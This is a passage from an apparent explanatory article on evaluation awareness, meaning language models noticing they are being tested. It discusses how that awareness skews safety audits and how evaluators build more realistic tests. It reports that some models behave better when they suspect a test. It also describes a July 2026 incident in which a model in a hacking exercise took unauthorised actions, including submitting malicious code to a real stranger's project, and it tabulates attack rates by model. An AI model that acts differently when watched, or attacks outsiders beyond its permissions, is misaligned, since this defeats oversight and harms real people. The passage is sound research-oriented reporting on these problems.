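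These results cast doubt on claims that larger models are more aware of tests, at least where the evidence comes from a single pair of wordings. They don't affect the evidence from models' own remarks. A model could also produce misleading test results without recognizing that it is being tested. If it is more careful whenever a prompt looks like a benchmark, its results will be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary conversations.

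### Acting differently

The best way to test whether awareness changes behaviour is to vary the awareness while keeping the scenario fixed. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, reports that Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal features linked to suspicion. The share of transcripts in which the model mentioned a test fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the feature, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Awareness therefore probably made the model look better than it was. But one of the features represented "fake or suspicious content", and suppressing it might also have made the model worse at noticing that a request was harmful.

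Anthropic found that the internal states of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, could largely distinguish tests from real use, and that the model mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models did. The effects on its behaviour were "only modest" so far.

Anthropic's later figures are harder to interpret. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal states examined each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company hardly says how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct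 the audit's results for the effect of test awareness.

### The July 2026 incident

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project after reasoning that the project's maintainer was a character in the exercise.

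Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation. They added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real outsider. With more clarifications, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause real harm. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and only three models clearly showed it when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real. A model's answer to a question about its situation is therefore a poor guide to how it will act in that situation.

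The researchers then tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a hacking exercise and an outsider whom the model had no permission to attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider | Runs in which it stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
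| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Believing that the environment is simulated may make an attack seem harmless, whereas suspecting a test of conduct gives a model a reason to refrain. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct, in only 2% of runs, although it identified that purpose in 45% when the researchers asked afterwards. The 2% can hardly have affected its attack rate. Even if voicing that suspicion always prevented an attack, the rate in the remaining runs would be 61%.

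The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the models are better aligned or better at spotting the test. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs, which would normally rule out a rate much above 1%. If it had suspected a test in 200 of them, the other 100 would rule out only rates above about 3%. The true limit is higher, because the 300 runs repeat the same 100 scenarios and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

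GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a different reason. The model usually stated that its tool results were fake, so it might have acted differently in a real exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because models also say this when they are wrong. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. In its study of other incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

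### Changing the details

Randomizing names, wording and layout removes the cues that depend on them. Devbunova's standard probe shows that layout can matter a great deal, so an evaluator whose items have a telltale format should vary it.

Invented scenarios usually share more than their format. Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), withheld the full results of tests that gave the model opportunities for crimes such as blackmail and attempted murder. The tests were many similar variants of three core scenarios, and the model often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic assumed that the model also had suspicions it didn't mention. Changing the names would not have helped, because every variant still offered an AI an oddly convenient chance to commit a serious crime. If a model writes the variants, its writing style can be another cue.

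### Building tests from real use

Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the task, such as an opportunity for sabotage, from cues in the environment, such as an unrealistic user or fake-looking tool results. To separate the two, they took these steps:

1. Record coding sessions in which UK AISI's own staff worked with Claude.
2. Have a model summarise each session as a task.
3. Run the tasks in a simulated environment, where another model plays the user and writes the tool results.
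4. Show the tested model a real session and a simulated one, and ask which is more likely to be a test.

The best model, the Opus 4.5 preview, chose correctly 62% of the time, and most of the others scored below the 50% expected from guessing. A score far below 50% would also show that a model was detecting a difference between the two kinds of session but mixing up which was which. However, Souly and colleagues describe the results as close to chance.

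Even in the same environment, every model found the invented sabotage tasks more test-like than real sessions. The environment did look more realistic than the basic version of Petri, the open-source testing tool the researchers built it from. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two, it judged the new environment's to be less test-like 74% of the time. Souly and colleagues think cues from the tasks themselves may be unavoidable, because people rarely give models these high-stakes tasks in practice. If people did, a model would be as suspicious of the real tasks as of the simulated ones, and a and b in the formula would be equal.

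Longterm Wiki reports two other results in the same direction. A realism filter in a later version of Petri reduced awareness by 47.3%, and OpenAI found "far lower" awareness in tests based on real use of its models. But filtering can also bias results. Petri can go back and try a different approach when a model mentions a test, so an evaluator who reports only the final attempt may be selecting runs in which the model suspected a test but didn't say so. Souly and colleagues therefore also report how often the model mentioned a test in any attempt and the average across all attempts.

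Real sessions contain users' private information, so an evaluator needs consent or has to remove identifying details, and removing them may make the sessions less realistic. UK AISI avoided this problem by using its own staff's sessions, but these cover only one organisation's work with one model, Sonnet 4.5.

The evaluator also gives up control over what the test contains. If an opportunity for serious sabotage arises in one real session out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of including none. The evaluator can add the opportunity to an otherwise unchanged real session, but this brings back some of the task cue. The evaluator then has to measure whether each new model notices the addition.
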